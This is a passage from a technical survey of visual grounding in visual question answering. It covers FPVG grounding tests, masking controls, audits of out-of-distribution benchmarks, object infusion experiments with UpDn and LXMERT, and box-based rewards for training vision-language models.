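Part of this result follows from how FPVG works. An answer that comes from the prior stays the same when the relevant objects are removed, so the test classifies it as badly grounded. Changing the answer frequencies then makes these same answers wrong. The figures are good evidence that FPVG detects reliance on the prior, but weaker evidence that improving a model's grounding would make it more accurate.

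The well-grounded answers of every neural model also got worse. If those models had read the relevant objects correctly, the change in frequencies should have made little difference. One possible explanation, as in the "fruit" example, is that an answer can depend on the right object and still follow the prior for that kind of object. VLR's rules contain no such prior, and its ratio did not fall.

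The ratios also explain why MMN was more accurate than UpDn out of distribution (36.5% against 30.8%), even though it was well grounded slightly less often. When the models relied on the relevant objects, MMN was right more often than UpDn.

### Dependence on detectors and annotations

FPVG counts a detected object as relevant if its box overlaps an annotated one by more than half (the shared area divided by the combined area). It excludes a box from the irrelevant set if the box covers more than a quarter of any relevant object. With the detector in the main comparison, an average image has 91 objects, of which 5 are relevant, 62 are irrelevant and 24 fall in neither set. With VinVL, an average image has 45 objects, of which 2 are relevant and 31 irrelevant. FPVG skips a question if the detector finds no relevant object, so changing the detector also changes which questions are covered.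 Reich and colleagues warn that comparisons across detectors may be inaccurate for these reasons.

The annotations can also be incomplete. For a question about the colour of a football player's jersey, they may list only one player when several in the picture wear the same jersey. Removing that player leaves the answer visible, so a model that correctly gives the same answer looks poorly grounded.

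FPVG scores also depend on how boxes are matched to annotations. Reich and Schultz tested one UpDn model on questions whose relevant objects the detector had recognised fully. The model was well grounded on 26.8% of these questions when boxes were matched by location alone, and on 12.9% when the name and properties also had to match. The stricter rule probably leaves some boxes of the same object in the irrelevant set, so the object remains visible when the "relevant" boxes are removed. FPVG percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models under identical conditions than for estimating how often a model uses the image.

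Newer tests still depend on locating the relevant region. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a test that uses a detector to find the object named in the question and then blurs it. On HallusionBench, which includes many questions about charts, the detector found nothing for about 19% of the samples, so the test blurred the whole image instead.

### Removal, masking and swapping

The inputs in FPVG's second and third runs are unlike those in ordinary training. A model that usually receives 91 objects may change its answer when given five just because the input is unfamiliar. Some correct answers also need context, and *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) argues that keeping only the relevant regions can remove information the model needs.

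Masking an irrelevant region of the same size can show how much masking itself lowers accuracy. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) used this control with Qwen3.5-4B on 524 questions. Accuracy was 37.0% with the relevant region masked and 59.2% with the control region masked. The control mask lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with the original images, so masking itself did little harm. On V\*, whose questions concern a single small object, the difference between the two masks was 38.7 points. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) uses same-sized random masks as a control on medical images. FPVG has no equivalent control that removes a similar number of irrelevant objects.

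*DocAttriBench* (2026) uses a design closer to FPVG's, but for questions about documents. It measures how likely the model is to produce the correct answer when it sees only the evidence, when only the evidence is masked, and when a random region of the same size is masked. Masking the evidence made the answer less likely in 98.8% of examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while hiding everything else made it slightly more likely. Such strong dependence is less surprising for documents, where the answer is often printed in one place and hard to guess.

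Questions about photographs of everyday scenes are easier to answer by guessing. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a certain object was present in pictures that contained it. They repeated the question after blacking out the object's exact shape, after blacking out the whole box around it, and after replacing it with something unrelated. The questions come from POPE, which tests whether models claim to see objects that are absent.

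| Model | "Yes", original | "Yes", shape masked | "Yes", box masked | "Yes", object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

A "yes" after the first mask may be reasonable, since a black patch shaped like a baseball glove is fair evidence of a glove. Replacement is a better test because the image looks more natural and the correct answer is now "no". The models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases, perhaps because a baseball field makes a glove likely. But these rates are far below the original rates, so the object influenced many answers.

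*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) also used images edited to change the correct answer. An ostrich might be given a third leg, for example, while the question still asked how many legs it had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of the 197 original images correctly, and on 131 of those it gave the same answer after the edit. Yet in about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a small network trained on its internal states could identify the new number partway through the computation, so the model had encoded the change even though its answer followed the prior.

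Zhou and colleagues also blurred images in seven steps and counted an answer as unchanged only if it was the same at every step. About half of the answers on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. They calculate that random guessing on a yes/no question would match the original answer seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that each guess is independent. A model that always answers "no" when the image is too blurred to use would repeat any original "no" seven times, so coincidence is as much of a problem here as it is for FPVG.

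### Grounding and reasoning as requirements for a correct answer

In all these tests, models still answer some questions correctly without the relevant region. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz ask when this shows a fault in the test questions as well as in the model. They start from the idea of a shortcut, a way of answering that works on some data but is not the intended solution. An ideal out-of-distribution test would make every shortcut fail.

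They argue that the intended solution in VQA always has two parts. The model must rely on the relevant part of the image (grounding), and it must draw the right conclusion from it (reasoning). With $A$ for a correct answer, $R$ for correct reasoning and $G$ for good grounding, the requirement is

$$A \rightarrow R \wedge G.$$

In words: on an ideal test, a correct answer implies both correct reasoning and good grounding.

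Corentin Kervadec's 2021 doctoral thesis proposed treating out-of-distribution accuracy as a measure of reasoning alone. Reich and Schultz object that, by this measure, a model could reason correctly about the wrong region and still count as having solved the task. Asked what colour the bananas are, it might read the colour of some lemons beside them and correctly answer "yellow". Grounding alone is not enough either, because a model can rely on the bananas in the image and still answer "yellow" only because bananas usually are yellow.

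Reasoning and grounding can each be good or bad, and the answer can be correct or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The requirement rules out the three in which the answer is correct but the reasoning, the grounding or both are bad. It allows all four combinations with a wrong answer, including the one where reasoning and grounding are both good. That can happen when an acceptable answer such as "man" doesn't match the annotated answer, "person".

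FPVG measures grounding and answer correctness, but not reasoning. Let $GC$ and $GW$ be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly and wrongly with good grounding, and let $BC$ and $BW$ be the corresponding shares with bad grounding. An ideal test should then have three properties, regardless of the model being tested.

1. No answer is both correct and badly grounded, so $BC = 0$.
2. Accuracy is $GC + BC$, so it equals $GC$.
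3. The share of well-grounded questions is $GC + GW$, which equals accuracy plus $GW$. Accuracy can therefore never be higher than the share of well-grounded questions.

For example, if a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it must be well grounded on at least those 60. The second and third properties follow from the first, so a test that fails all three does not have three independent pieces of evidence against it. Reich and Schultz expect real tests to satisfy these properties only approximately, since no test controls everything.

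### Four out-of-distribution tests

They applied these criteria to GQA-CP-large, VQA-HAT-CP, VQA-CP (in the version built from VQA v2) and GQA-OOD.

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) introduced GQA-OOD in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* Unlike the other three, GQA-OOD keeps the original training data. Kervadec and colleagues grouped the existing test questions by type and subject, so that the colours of roses form one group and the colours of violets another. They kept the groups with uneven answers and called an answer rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. Suppose the roses are red in 60 questions, white in 20, yellow in 10 and blue in 10. The average is 25, so the limit is 30, and every colour but red is rare.

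UpDn scored 42.1% on the rare answers and 49.1% on the common ones. A model that saw only the question got 24.0% of the rare answers right. Three methods for weakening the language prior lowered UpDn's score on rare answers to between 30.8% and 35.7%. The method that scored 32.2% on rare answers had scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, compared with 40.1% for UpDn. A large gain on VQA-CP therefore may not carry over to rare answers elsewhere.

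For the audit, Reich and Schultz trained UpDn and a reduced version of LXMERT five times on each split and averaged the results. They left out LXMERT on VQA-HAT-CP because that dataset is small. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Well grounded | Correct, well grounded | Correct, badly grounded | Badly grounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
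| GQA-CP-large, UpDn | 44.60% | 23.46% | 14.94% | 29.66% | 67% |
| GQA-CP-large, LXMERT | 53.51% | 23.69% | 17.29% | 36.22% | 68% |
| GQA-OOD, UpDn | 43.72% | 26.78% | 15.82% | 27.90% | 64% |
| GQA-OOD, LXMERT | 47.09% | 25.08% | 16.06% | 31.03% | 66% |
| VQA-CP, UpDn | 41.53% | 23.54% | 14.16% | 36.15% | 72% |
| VQA-CP, LXMERT | 42.24% | 17.44% | 11.30% | 39.81% | 78% |
| VQA-HAT-CP, UpDn | 40.80% | 26.57% | 11.83% | 33.94% | 74% |

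The results of all four tests are far from ideal. Models answer 28–40% of all questions correctly but with bad grounding, a share that should be close to zero. Accuracy should not exceed the share of well-grounded questions, but it is at least 14 percentage points higher in every test.

The two kinds of correct answer should add up to accuracy, and they do in the GQA rows, but in the VQA rows their sum is too high. For UpDn on VQA-CP, the sum is 50.31%, while accuracy is 41.53%. Reich and Schultz explain that the two figures use different scoring. An answer that only one of the ten people gave counts as one-third correct in the accuracy figure but as fully correct in FPVG. The last column divides by the sum because dividing 36.15 by 41.53 would mix the two scoring methods and give 87%.

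Out-of-distribution tests are still better than in-distribution ones. UpDn scored 64.53% on the in-distribution version of GQA-CP-large, 19.9 points more than on the out-of-distribution version. Correct but badly grounded answers account for 16.2 points of the difference, and well-grounded ones for only 3.7. Changing the answer frequencies mainly removes correct answers that did not depend on the relevant objects, as intended, but many of them remain.

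Coincidence probably inflates these figures, especially on yes/no questions. When Reich and Schultz excluded yes/no questions, the badly grounded share of UpDn's correct answers fell to 54% on GQA-CP-large, 51% on GQA-OOD and 61% on both VQA tests. FPVG can also produce low values. On GQA-AUG, a test that Reich and Schultz built by altering the relevant objects, VLR answered 81% of questions correctly, and only 4% of all its answers were correct but badly grounded.

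### Separate changes in accuracy and grounding

If many answers on a test can be correct without being grounded, a model can become more accurate by giving more of these answers. On GQA-CP-large, LXMERT was 8.9 points more accurate than UpDn, but its share of well-grounded questions was only 0.2 points higher. Correct but badly grounded answers accounted for 6.6 of the 8.9 points. On VQA-CP, LXMERT was slightly more accurate than UpDn, but its grounding was six points worse.

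Grounding can also improve without a gain in accuracy. In the comparison of model designs, the percentage of questions on which VLR was well grounded was about eleven points higher than for UpDn, but VLR was slightly less accurate. On VQA-HAT-CP, Reich and Schultz found that VisFIS and attention alignment could improve grounding considerably without a consistent gain in accuracy. A model may rely on the right object but misread it, or lack the reasoning the question requires. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that newer models, too, often attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly.

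Newer models also answer correctly without the required visual evidence. *Composition, Not Conversation* supplied visual information in stages and found that 39.3% of correct answers came before that evidence had arrived. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy exceeded a measure of grounding for all eight models, by 6.3 points for GPT-4o and up to 14.1 for an older model. This measure differs from FPVG, so the gaps are not comparable with those in the audit.

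The gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CP would therefore have been poor evidence of better grounding even if random regions had not produced the same gains. The same accuracy with human and random regions also does not prove the same grounding, as Han and colleagues' results for HINT had already suggested.

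## Experiments that put the relevant object into the model's input

UpDn and LXMERT receive only the objects that a detector has found, so if the detector misses the bananas in an image, no training method can make the model rely on them. Reich and Schultz raised this objection to the earlier experiments with human-marked regions in January 2024. They argue that researchers trained methods such as HINT and VisFIS largely on unsuitable examples, then tested them on many questions where good grounding was impossible. Correcting both problems might show that the methods work better than they seemed to.

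### Matching by location and by content

Human cues mark places in a photograph, so researchers have to work out which detected objects the cues refer to. They have usually matched by location, giving a detected object a higher score the more its box overlaps the marked object, whatever label the detector gave it. Reich and Schultz compared this with matching by content, which also requires the object's name and attributes to agree with the annotation. Objects that meet all the requirements get the highest score, and all others get the lowest.

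Suppose the annotation for a photograph is "banana, green". With invented overlaps, the two methods give these cues.

| Detected object | Overlap with the annotated bananas | Cue by location | Cue by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, green | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Leaf, green | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Basket, brown | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Sign, white | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the detector had missed the bananas, matching by location would leave the leaf and the basket as the most relevant objects. HINT would then train the model to base its answer on them.

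In the GQA training questions, matching by location, the usual method, marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by content marked 2.6, so more than half of the objects in the usual cues were wrong. Only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them, compared with 27% of the in-distribution test questions and 26% of the out-of-distribution ones.

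These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the criterion is strict. A detected object labelled "fruit" instead of "banana" fails the criterion, although a model might still get the answer from it. The labels also only summarize what the detector computes, so the vector that UpDn normally receives for an object may contain evidence of a banana even when the most likely label is "lemon".

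### Models trained on annotated objects

Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues had already argued in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (2021) that faulty detection harms grounding by pushing models towards the language prior. When the necessary object is missing from the input, the prior is often the best guide to the answer, so ordinary training strengthens the model's reliance on it.

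In one experiment, a small version of LXMERT was trained on GQA with all the annotated objects in each picture, including those irrelevant to the question, in place of the detected ones. On GQA-OOD, which tests rare answers, the accuracy of the ordinary model with detected objects dropped sharply as the correct answers became rarer, while the accuracy of the model with annotated objects depended much less on rarity. *VisQA* (2021), which describes a tool for inspecting such models, reports that on difficult questions with rare answers, accuracy was about 80% with annotated objects and 20% with detected ones.

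That comparison favours the model with annotated objects, because it also had perfect input during the test. It would have scored higher even if it had learned to reason no better. Kervadec and colleagues avoided this problem in their next experiment by continuing the model's training on detected objects, so that it could answer questions about ordinary images. It was more accurate than a model trained only on detected objects, both overall and on infrequent answers. *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (2021) added a loss that trains the model to predict the reasoning steps for each question, so that it would lose less of its reasoning ability in the switch to detected objects.

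### Symbolic features and infusion

Reich and Schultz built symbolic features so that they could correct individual objects in the input, which is impractical with ordinary features because people can't read "banana" or "green" from 2,048 numbers. Symbolic features represent each object with 604 numbers: 300 for its name, 300 for its attributes and four for its position. The name and attribute numbers are word vectors, so the model in effect receives the words "banana" and "green" and a location. Each image has up to 100 such objects.

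They then corrected the input for each training question, a step they call infusion.

1. If a detected object is in the right place but has the wrong name or attributes, they replace these with the annotated ones.
2. If no detected object is in the right place, they add a new one from the annotations.
3. They leave all other objects as the detector found them, including its mistakes.

Reich and Schultz used infusion only in training and tested every model with ordinary detected objects, so easier test input cannot explain a higher score. They report accuracy on the full tests and on the subset of questions for which the detector had found all the relevant information. For the out-of-distribution test on GQA-CP-large, that subset contains about 42,000 of the 161,000 questions.

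### Accuracy with and without infusion

The table shows UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy in 2024. "Complete" is the subset with all the relevant information. The supervised models without infusion used cues matched by location, as in earlier work, and those with infusion used cues matched by content.

| Training method | No infusion, all questions | No infusion, complete | Infusion, all questions | Infusion, complete |
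|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 43.18% | 55.92% | 45.40% | 62.54% |
| Attention alignment | 42.30% | 55.25% | 46.84% | 66.17% |
| HINT | 41.77% | 54.83% | 46.47% | 64.17% |
| SCR | 42.89% | 56.13% | 46.63% | 64.34% |
| VisFIS | 44.06% | 57.60% | 48.67% | 68.84% |

Without infusion, three of the four methods (attention alignment, HINT and SCR) scored below answers-only training on the full test, and the fourth, VisFIS, scored 0.9 points above answers-only training. With infusion, all four beat answers-only training on both sets of questions.

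Much of the improvement came from the better input that infusion provides, not from supervising attention or sensitivity. Infusion alone raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the full test and 6.6 points on the complete questions. On top of infusion, VisFIS added 3.3 and 6.3 points, attention alignment added 1.4 and 3.6, and HINT and SCR each added between 1.1 and 1.8. Infusion therefore contributed more than every supervision method except VisFIS, which contributed about as much as infusion on the complete questions.

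The effect of supervision still seems to depend on the input, as the objection predicts. VisFIS's gain over answers-only training was almost four times as large with infusion as without it. Attention alignment, which did slightly worse than answers-only training without infusion, did better than it with infusion.

Reich and Schultz do not show how much these GQA scores vary between training runs. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, they trained UpDn five times on the same split, and individual runs were up to 0.66 points from the average. Two runs could differ by about 1.3 points by chance, which is enough to explain the gains from HINT and SCR on the full test, but not the larger gain from VisFIS.

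Infusion alone raised in-distribution accuracy from 75.22% to 78.78% on the complete questions but lowered it from 62.12% to 61.16% on the full test, so accuracy on the remaining questions must have fallen from about 57% to 55%. Kervadec and colleagues' argument would explain this drop. In ordinary training, a model often has to guess from the prior because an object is missing, and infusion removes most of those cases. Out of distribution, where such guesses help less, accuracy on the remaining questions stayed at about 39%.

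### Better input without marked objects

Infusion corrects only the objects relevant to the question, which makes them more reliable than the others. This difference gives the model some information about relevance even without a supervision loss, so a model could learn to favour those objects.

Reich and Schultz also trained UpDn on annotated objects alone, much as Kervadec and colleagues had. All the objects are then equally reliable, so their accuracy does not distinguish the relevant ones. This model scored 46.88% on the full out-of-distribution test and 63.78% on the complete questions, slightly more than with infusion. The gain from better input therefore does not seem to depend on marking which objects are relevant. In-distribution accuracy fell sharply, from 62.12% to 55.46%, probably because the detected objects in the test differ so much from the annotated ones in training.

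Adding supervision to these clean inputs produced no consistent benefit. HINT and SCR each raised the full out-of-distribution score to 47.26%. VisFIS lowered it to 46.09% and attention alignment lowered it to 45.49%, although these two methods had gained the most on the complete questions with infusion. Having the right object in the input is therefore not enough to make supervision useful. The mismatch between training and test objects may have hidden a benefit, but it also affected answers-only training.

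### Accurate cues and the missing random control

With infusion, Reich and Schultz trained each method once with cues matched by location and once with cues matched by content. The inputs were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cues. The table gives the gain over infusion alone on the complete out-of-distribution questions, in percentage points.

| Method | Cues by location | Cues by content |
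|---|---|---|
| Attention alignment | 1.45 | 3.63 |
| HINT | 0.89 | 1.63 |
| SCR | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| VisFIS | 3.86 | 6.30 |

More accurate cues helped every method. Attention alignment and VisFIS gained more than two points, which is evidence that they make some use of what the cues mark. HINT and SCR gained less than a point. Matching by content also turns graded scores into all-or-nothing ones, and these sharper targets may be easier to learn from regardless of their accuracy.

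Cues matched by location are still far from random, since they include the relevant objects along with some of their neighbours. Reich and Schultz did not train any of the methods on random or inverted cues with infusion. Shrestha and colleagues' control for HINT and SCR and Ying and colleagues' control for VisFIS both used ordinary detected objects.

This gap matters most for HINT and SCR. Their earlier gains on VQA-CP did not depend on which regions were chosen, and there is no proof that their smaller gains with infusion do. However, the old explanation, that these methods make the model forget the prior, does not fit these results very well, because forgetting should lower in-distribution accuracy and neither method lowered it with infusion. Reich and Schultz also used Ying and colleagues' settings, which give both losses very little weight, so the methods had little opportunity to disrupt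 the prior or improve grounding.

VisFIS's gain is less likely to be unrelated to the regions, because random regions made it worse than answers-only training on ordinary inputs. But nobody knows how much of its 6.3-point gain would remain with infusion and random cues. The corrected objects would still be in the input, and the model could learn to use them from the answers alone. A fair control would keep the infused objects and the loss weights, draw new random cues in every epoch, and compare the result with infusion alone. If attention alignment then lost its gain, that would be good evidence that human-marked regions had taught the model where to look.

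### Effects on grounding

Accuracy alone does not show whether the models relied more on the relevant objects, so Reich and Schultz also applied FPVG, the test that removes relevant or irrelevant objects. They used the complete in-distribution questions and matched the objects by content. Ordinary UpDn was well grounded on 12.9% of these questions, and infusion alone raised this to 18.1%. The figure was about 19% when HINT or SCR was added to infusion, 21.4% with attention alignment and 22.5% with VisFIS.

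The attention alignment result is in one way more convincing than the VisFIS result, because attention alignment, unlike VisFIS, does not train the model to answer with objects missing. Its gain in grounding was about as large when Reich and Schultz matched the test objects by location, so the gain does not depend on using the same matching rule in training and testing.

Even with infusion, the layers after the attention step can ignore the object it selects, as Selvaraju and colleagues had warned. However, the ordinary answer loss should train those layers to use the object when it reliably contains the answer, but not when it is a mislabelled leaf. This would explain why the same method helped only after infusion, though Reich and Schultz did not measure the later layers separately.

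### Weaker results with LXMERT

The results are less favourable for LXMERT. Reich and Schultz used a reduced version, pre-trained only on the GQA-CP-large training set, and did not use it to test attention alignment. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Training method | No infusion, all questions | No infusion, complete | Infusion, all questions | Infusion, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
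| Answers only | 51.79% | 64.18% | 52.69% | 69.90% |
| HINT | 48.64% | 62.03% | 50.97% | 67.66% |
| SCR | 51.87% | 64.57% | 52.77% | 70.00% |
| VisFIS | 47.43% | 60.87% | 53.27% | 72.73% |

Infusion alone again helped, especially on the complete questions. Adding HINT to infusion lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the full test and 2.2 points on the complete questions. It also lowered the share of well-grounded answers. HINT therefore did not help this model even with correct objects and accurate cues.

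SCR made practically no difference. Its out-of-distribution scores were the same with both kinds of cue, so its loss probably had almost no influence on training. On the full test, VisFIS lowered the model's score by more than four points without infusion and raised it by 0.6 points with infusion. On the complete questions, with infusion, VisFIS raised the score by 2.8 points, less than half of its gain on UpDn.

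### No consistent benefit on VQA-HAT-CP

GQA suits infusion unusually well because a program generated its questions from the same annotations that infusion uses. People wrote the questions in VQA-HAT-CP, and Reich and Schultz first had to work out which annotated objects the dataset's relevance maps covered. They did this using HINT's ratio and the same threshold as VisFIS.

The annotations came from MS COCO, the source of the VQA dataset's photographs. They cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and include no attributes. For the question "What color are the bananas?", infusion could therefore add a missing banana but not its colour.

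Reich and Schultz trained UpDn five times with each method and tested it on "other" questions. These are the average out-of-distribution results with infusion.

| Training method | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, complete | Well grounded, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 25.65% | 28.56% | 8.37% |
| Attention alignment | 23.13% | 26.63% | 15.25% |
| HINT | 26.21% | 28.90% | 8.42% |
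| SCR | 25.66% | 28.34% | 8.27% |
| VisFIS | 24.87% | 28.62% | 18.73% |

Without infusion, models trained only on answers scored 24.38% on all questions and 26.84% on the complete ones. Infusion may have helped by one or two percentage points, but individual runs differed from their averages by about as much.

VisFIS more than doubled the share of well-grounded answers and left accuracy on the complete questions unchanged. Attention alignment also greatly improved grounding, but accuracy fell by about two points. On this dataset, supervision made answers depend more on the marked objects but did not make them more accurate.

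The objects may not contain the information needed to answer these questions. Many require common sense or details that a name such as "person" leaves out. Reich and Schultz recommend using GQA for this kind of analysis because its annotations are better and relevance is easier to define. That is reasonable for a controlled experiment, but it means the favourable results come from questions whose answers are already in the annotations. The training set of 32,000 questions, compared with 580,000 for GQA, may also have been a disadvantage.

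### Changing the object and the answer together

Later in 2024, Reich and Schultz built GQA-AUG, a test that a model can hardly pass without using the relevant object. They started from about 16,000 GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat". For each question, they picked up to ten other names from the same category, such as "dog" and "bird". They changed the relevant objects in the symbolic input to match each new name and left the question as it was. This produced about 156,000 altered examples.

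A model that ignores the altered objects gives the same answer to every version of a question, so it can be right on at most one. With almost ten versions per question, its accuracy could not be much above 10%.

Reich and Schultz tested UpDn, LXMERT, MMN and MAC with and without infusion, using none of the losses based on human cues. They also tested VLR, which applies fixed rules to the list of objects.

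| Model | Altered, no infusion | Altered, infusion | Original, no infusion | Original, infusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 16.27% | 64.36% | 40.09% | 41.67% |
| LXMERT | 13.79% | 58.66% | 41.95% | 42.17% |
| MMN | 21.07% | 59.86% | 43.09% | 43.77% |
| MAC | 15.79% | 63.91% | 40.44% | 40.83% |
| VLR | 81.23% | | 39.08% | |

Without infusion, the neural networks scored only slightly above what a model could get by ignoring the change. With infusion, UpDn's accuracy on the altered questions rose by 48 points, and its share of well-grounded answers rose from 27% to 66%. The share of answers that were well grounded but wrong fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, which Reich and Schultz take as a sign of better reasoning. Infusion leaves the answer frequencies in the training data unchanged, so a shifted prior cannot explain these gains.

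These results are strong evidence that ordinary networks can learn to use the relevant object without any supervision of attention or sensitivity. If the training input reliably contains the object, learning from the answers is enough for most of these questions. The networks still scored below VLR's 81%, so they had not learned the task as completely as a system that looks up the object.

Part of the gain comes from the similarity between infused training examples and altered test examples, since the relevant object has the correct label in both. If the question is "What animal is on the sofa?" and the answer is "cat", an infused training input always contains an object labeled "cat", so the model can learn to find the animal and repeat its label. With the detector's own labels, repeating the label often gives the wrong answer.

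On the original questions, which keep the detector's mistakes, infusion raised UpDn's accuracy by only 1.6 points and that of the other networks by less than one. VLR itself scored just 39% on these questions because it reads its answers from the labels and repeats the detector's errors. GQA-AUG is therefore a good test of whether a model uses a correctly labelled object, but a poor guide to accuracy on real photographs.

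### From object labels to pixels

In all of Reich and Schultz's GQA experiments, the detector does the visual recognition before the VQA model starts. "Looking at the bananas" means selecting the list entry that contains the words "banana" and "green". A model that learns to do this learns a form of grounding without learning to tell a green banana from a yellow one. Supervision might help less when the model must also recognise the object, or it might help more if it directs learning to the right pixels.

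Infusion also requires annotations of the relevant objects, with their names and attributes, for every training question. Few datasets outside GQA and computer-generated scenes have them. Reich and Schultz present infusion as a way to analyse training methods, and acknowledge that it does not carry over directly to the features that stronger models use. Using such detailed annotations to improve the detector might also work better, although Reich and Schultz did not test that.

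Most current models process the image without a separate object detector, so the original objection does not apply to them in the same form. The accuracy of the region labels still seems to matter. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL 8B with a loss that compares the final layer's attention from the answer to the image with a map of the labelled region. The model received ordinary images and answered without writing out its reasoning. Only two of the sources of region labels gave better results than training on answers alone.

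## Training large vision-language models to mark regions before they answer

UpDn chooses from a fixed list of answers, so researchers who wanted it to rely on the bananas had to train its attention or its sensitivity. A large vision-language model generates text, so it can write the coordinates of a box around the bananas and then write "green". Researchers can score both the box and the answer. But the model still receives the whole photograph, so a correct box does not prove that the model based its answer on the region inside the box.

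### Boxes and crops in the output

*Visual CoT* (2024) introduced a large dataset for this kind of training. Each example has a question, an answer and a box around the region needed to answer the question. The model is prompted to give the box before the answer. One such box is [163, 44, 206, 67], which lists the left, top, right and bottom edges of a region 43 pixels wide and 23 high.

Supervised fine-tuning treats the box as ordinary text. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the pieces of text that make up the box and the answer, the loss is

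$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, I, Q),$$

where $I$ is the image and $Q$ the question. The model learns to predict each piece from the image, the question and the text so far. Nothing in this loss requires the answer to depend on the box. If the question and the full image are enough to predict "green", the model can learn to ignore the coordinates it has just written.

The boxes often come from another model because human annotation is expensive. *VGR* (2025) uses an annotation model to write reasoning that includes boxes, and prompts it to choose large, important areas rather than small ones. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) uses boxes from Gemini. In a manual check of 1,000 examples, about 98% were correct, so errors in the boxes are probably a smaller problem here than in the older experiments with detected objects.

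Regions could also come from human gaze. *Voila-A* (2024) aligns vision-language models with their users' gaze. Where people look depends partly on the question, but they also look at conspicuous things that are irrelevant to it. Matching their gaze is therefore weaker evidence of grounding than matching the region needed to answer the question.

Systems differ in what they do after the model writes a box. In *GRIT* (2025), the coordinates are part of the written reasoning, and the model just keeps writing. In *DeepEyes* (2025), a program crops the image to those coordinates and adds the crop to the model's input. The model can then answer or write coordinates for another crop. This approach is often called "thinking with images".

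### A reward for the answer and the box

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and a fixed rule gives each one a reward. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

A reward for boxes normally uses intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's box and the annotated box divided by their combined area. Suppose the annotated box around green bananas is [100, 100, 300, 200] and the model outputs [150, 100, 350, 200]. Each box covers 20,000 pixels and they share 15,000, so the combined area is 25,000 and the IoU is 0.6.

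*VideoSeg-R1* (2025), which trains a model to find objects in videos, gives a simple rule for turning overlap into a reward. With a point for a correct answer added to it, the rule would work for VQA:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{m}{\max(N, K)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of annotated boxes, $K$ the number of boxes the model wrote, and $m$ the number of matched pairs with an IoU above 0.5. The model gets a full point for one good box around the bananas but only half a point if it also marks the market stall, so it can't raise its score by marking everything.

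Suppose the model writes four responses to "What color are the bananas?"

| Answer | IoU of the box | Reward for the answer only | Reward for answer and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| green | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1 |

If the reward depends only on the answer, training encourages both "green" responses equally, including the one that marked the wrong place. With the box term added, training encourages only the first response. But it also stops discouraging the third response, which gives the wrong answer, because that response now earns the average reward.

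*MultihopSpatial* (2026) found a trade-off between localisation and answer accuracy on questions about spatial relations. Adding a box term to the reward gave the best localisation, with an average IoU of 72.4%, but the paper reports that some of the training then went into improving boxes instead of choosing the right answer.

*Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) is more favourable. Its method, TreeVGR, first fine-tunes a model to write boxes and then adds an overlap term to the reward. The paper reports that training works better with the overlap term than without it, and that both accuracy and overlap improved on its own test, TreeBench. This ablation is useful, but it doesn't show whether the boxes have to be correct. Comparing HINT with plain UpDn left the same question open until researchers tried random regions.

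Researchers have also returned to attention alignment in this setting. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-4B with reinforcement learning and adds a loss that increases attention from response tokens to annotated evidence boxes. The loss applies only to responses that earned a positive reward, and accuracy fell when the researchers applied it to all responses. They argue that aligning a wrong response with the right evidence teaches the model a misleading connection. Attention to the evidence was higher than with ordinary GRPO, which is expected because the loss trains the model to increase it.

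### Rewards without annotated boxes

Collecting boxes is costly, so several systems reward only the answer and let the model learn where to look. *HART* (2026) points out that such training does not directly optimise grounding. In the table above, this training would have encouraged a box in the wrong place.

As a result, boxes can become too large. *Ground-R1* (2025) reports that standard GRPO favours large, conspicuous regions and gradually stops exploring small ones that might contain the evidence. This is unsurprising, since a crop of half the photograph is likely to contain the relevant object, and an answer reward does not penalise the extra area. A modified training method produced boxes with a higher IoU, especially after about 600 steps.

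However, tighter boxes are not always better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models' crops with annotated evidence and found that Qwen3-VL models tended to choose loose crops that contained all the evidence. DeepEyes often chose tighter crops, but this did not make its answers more accurate. A reward for overlap with the annotated evidence penalises a loose crop even if the extra context does no harm.

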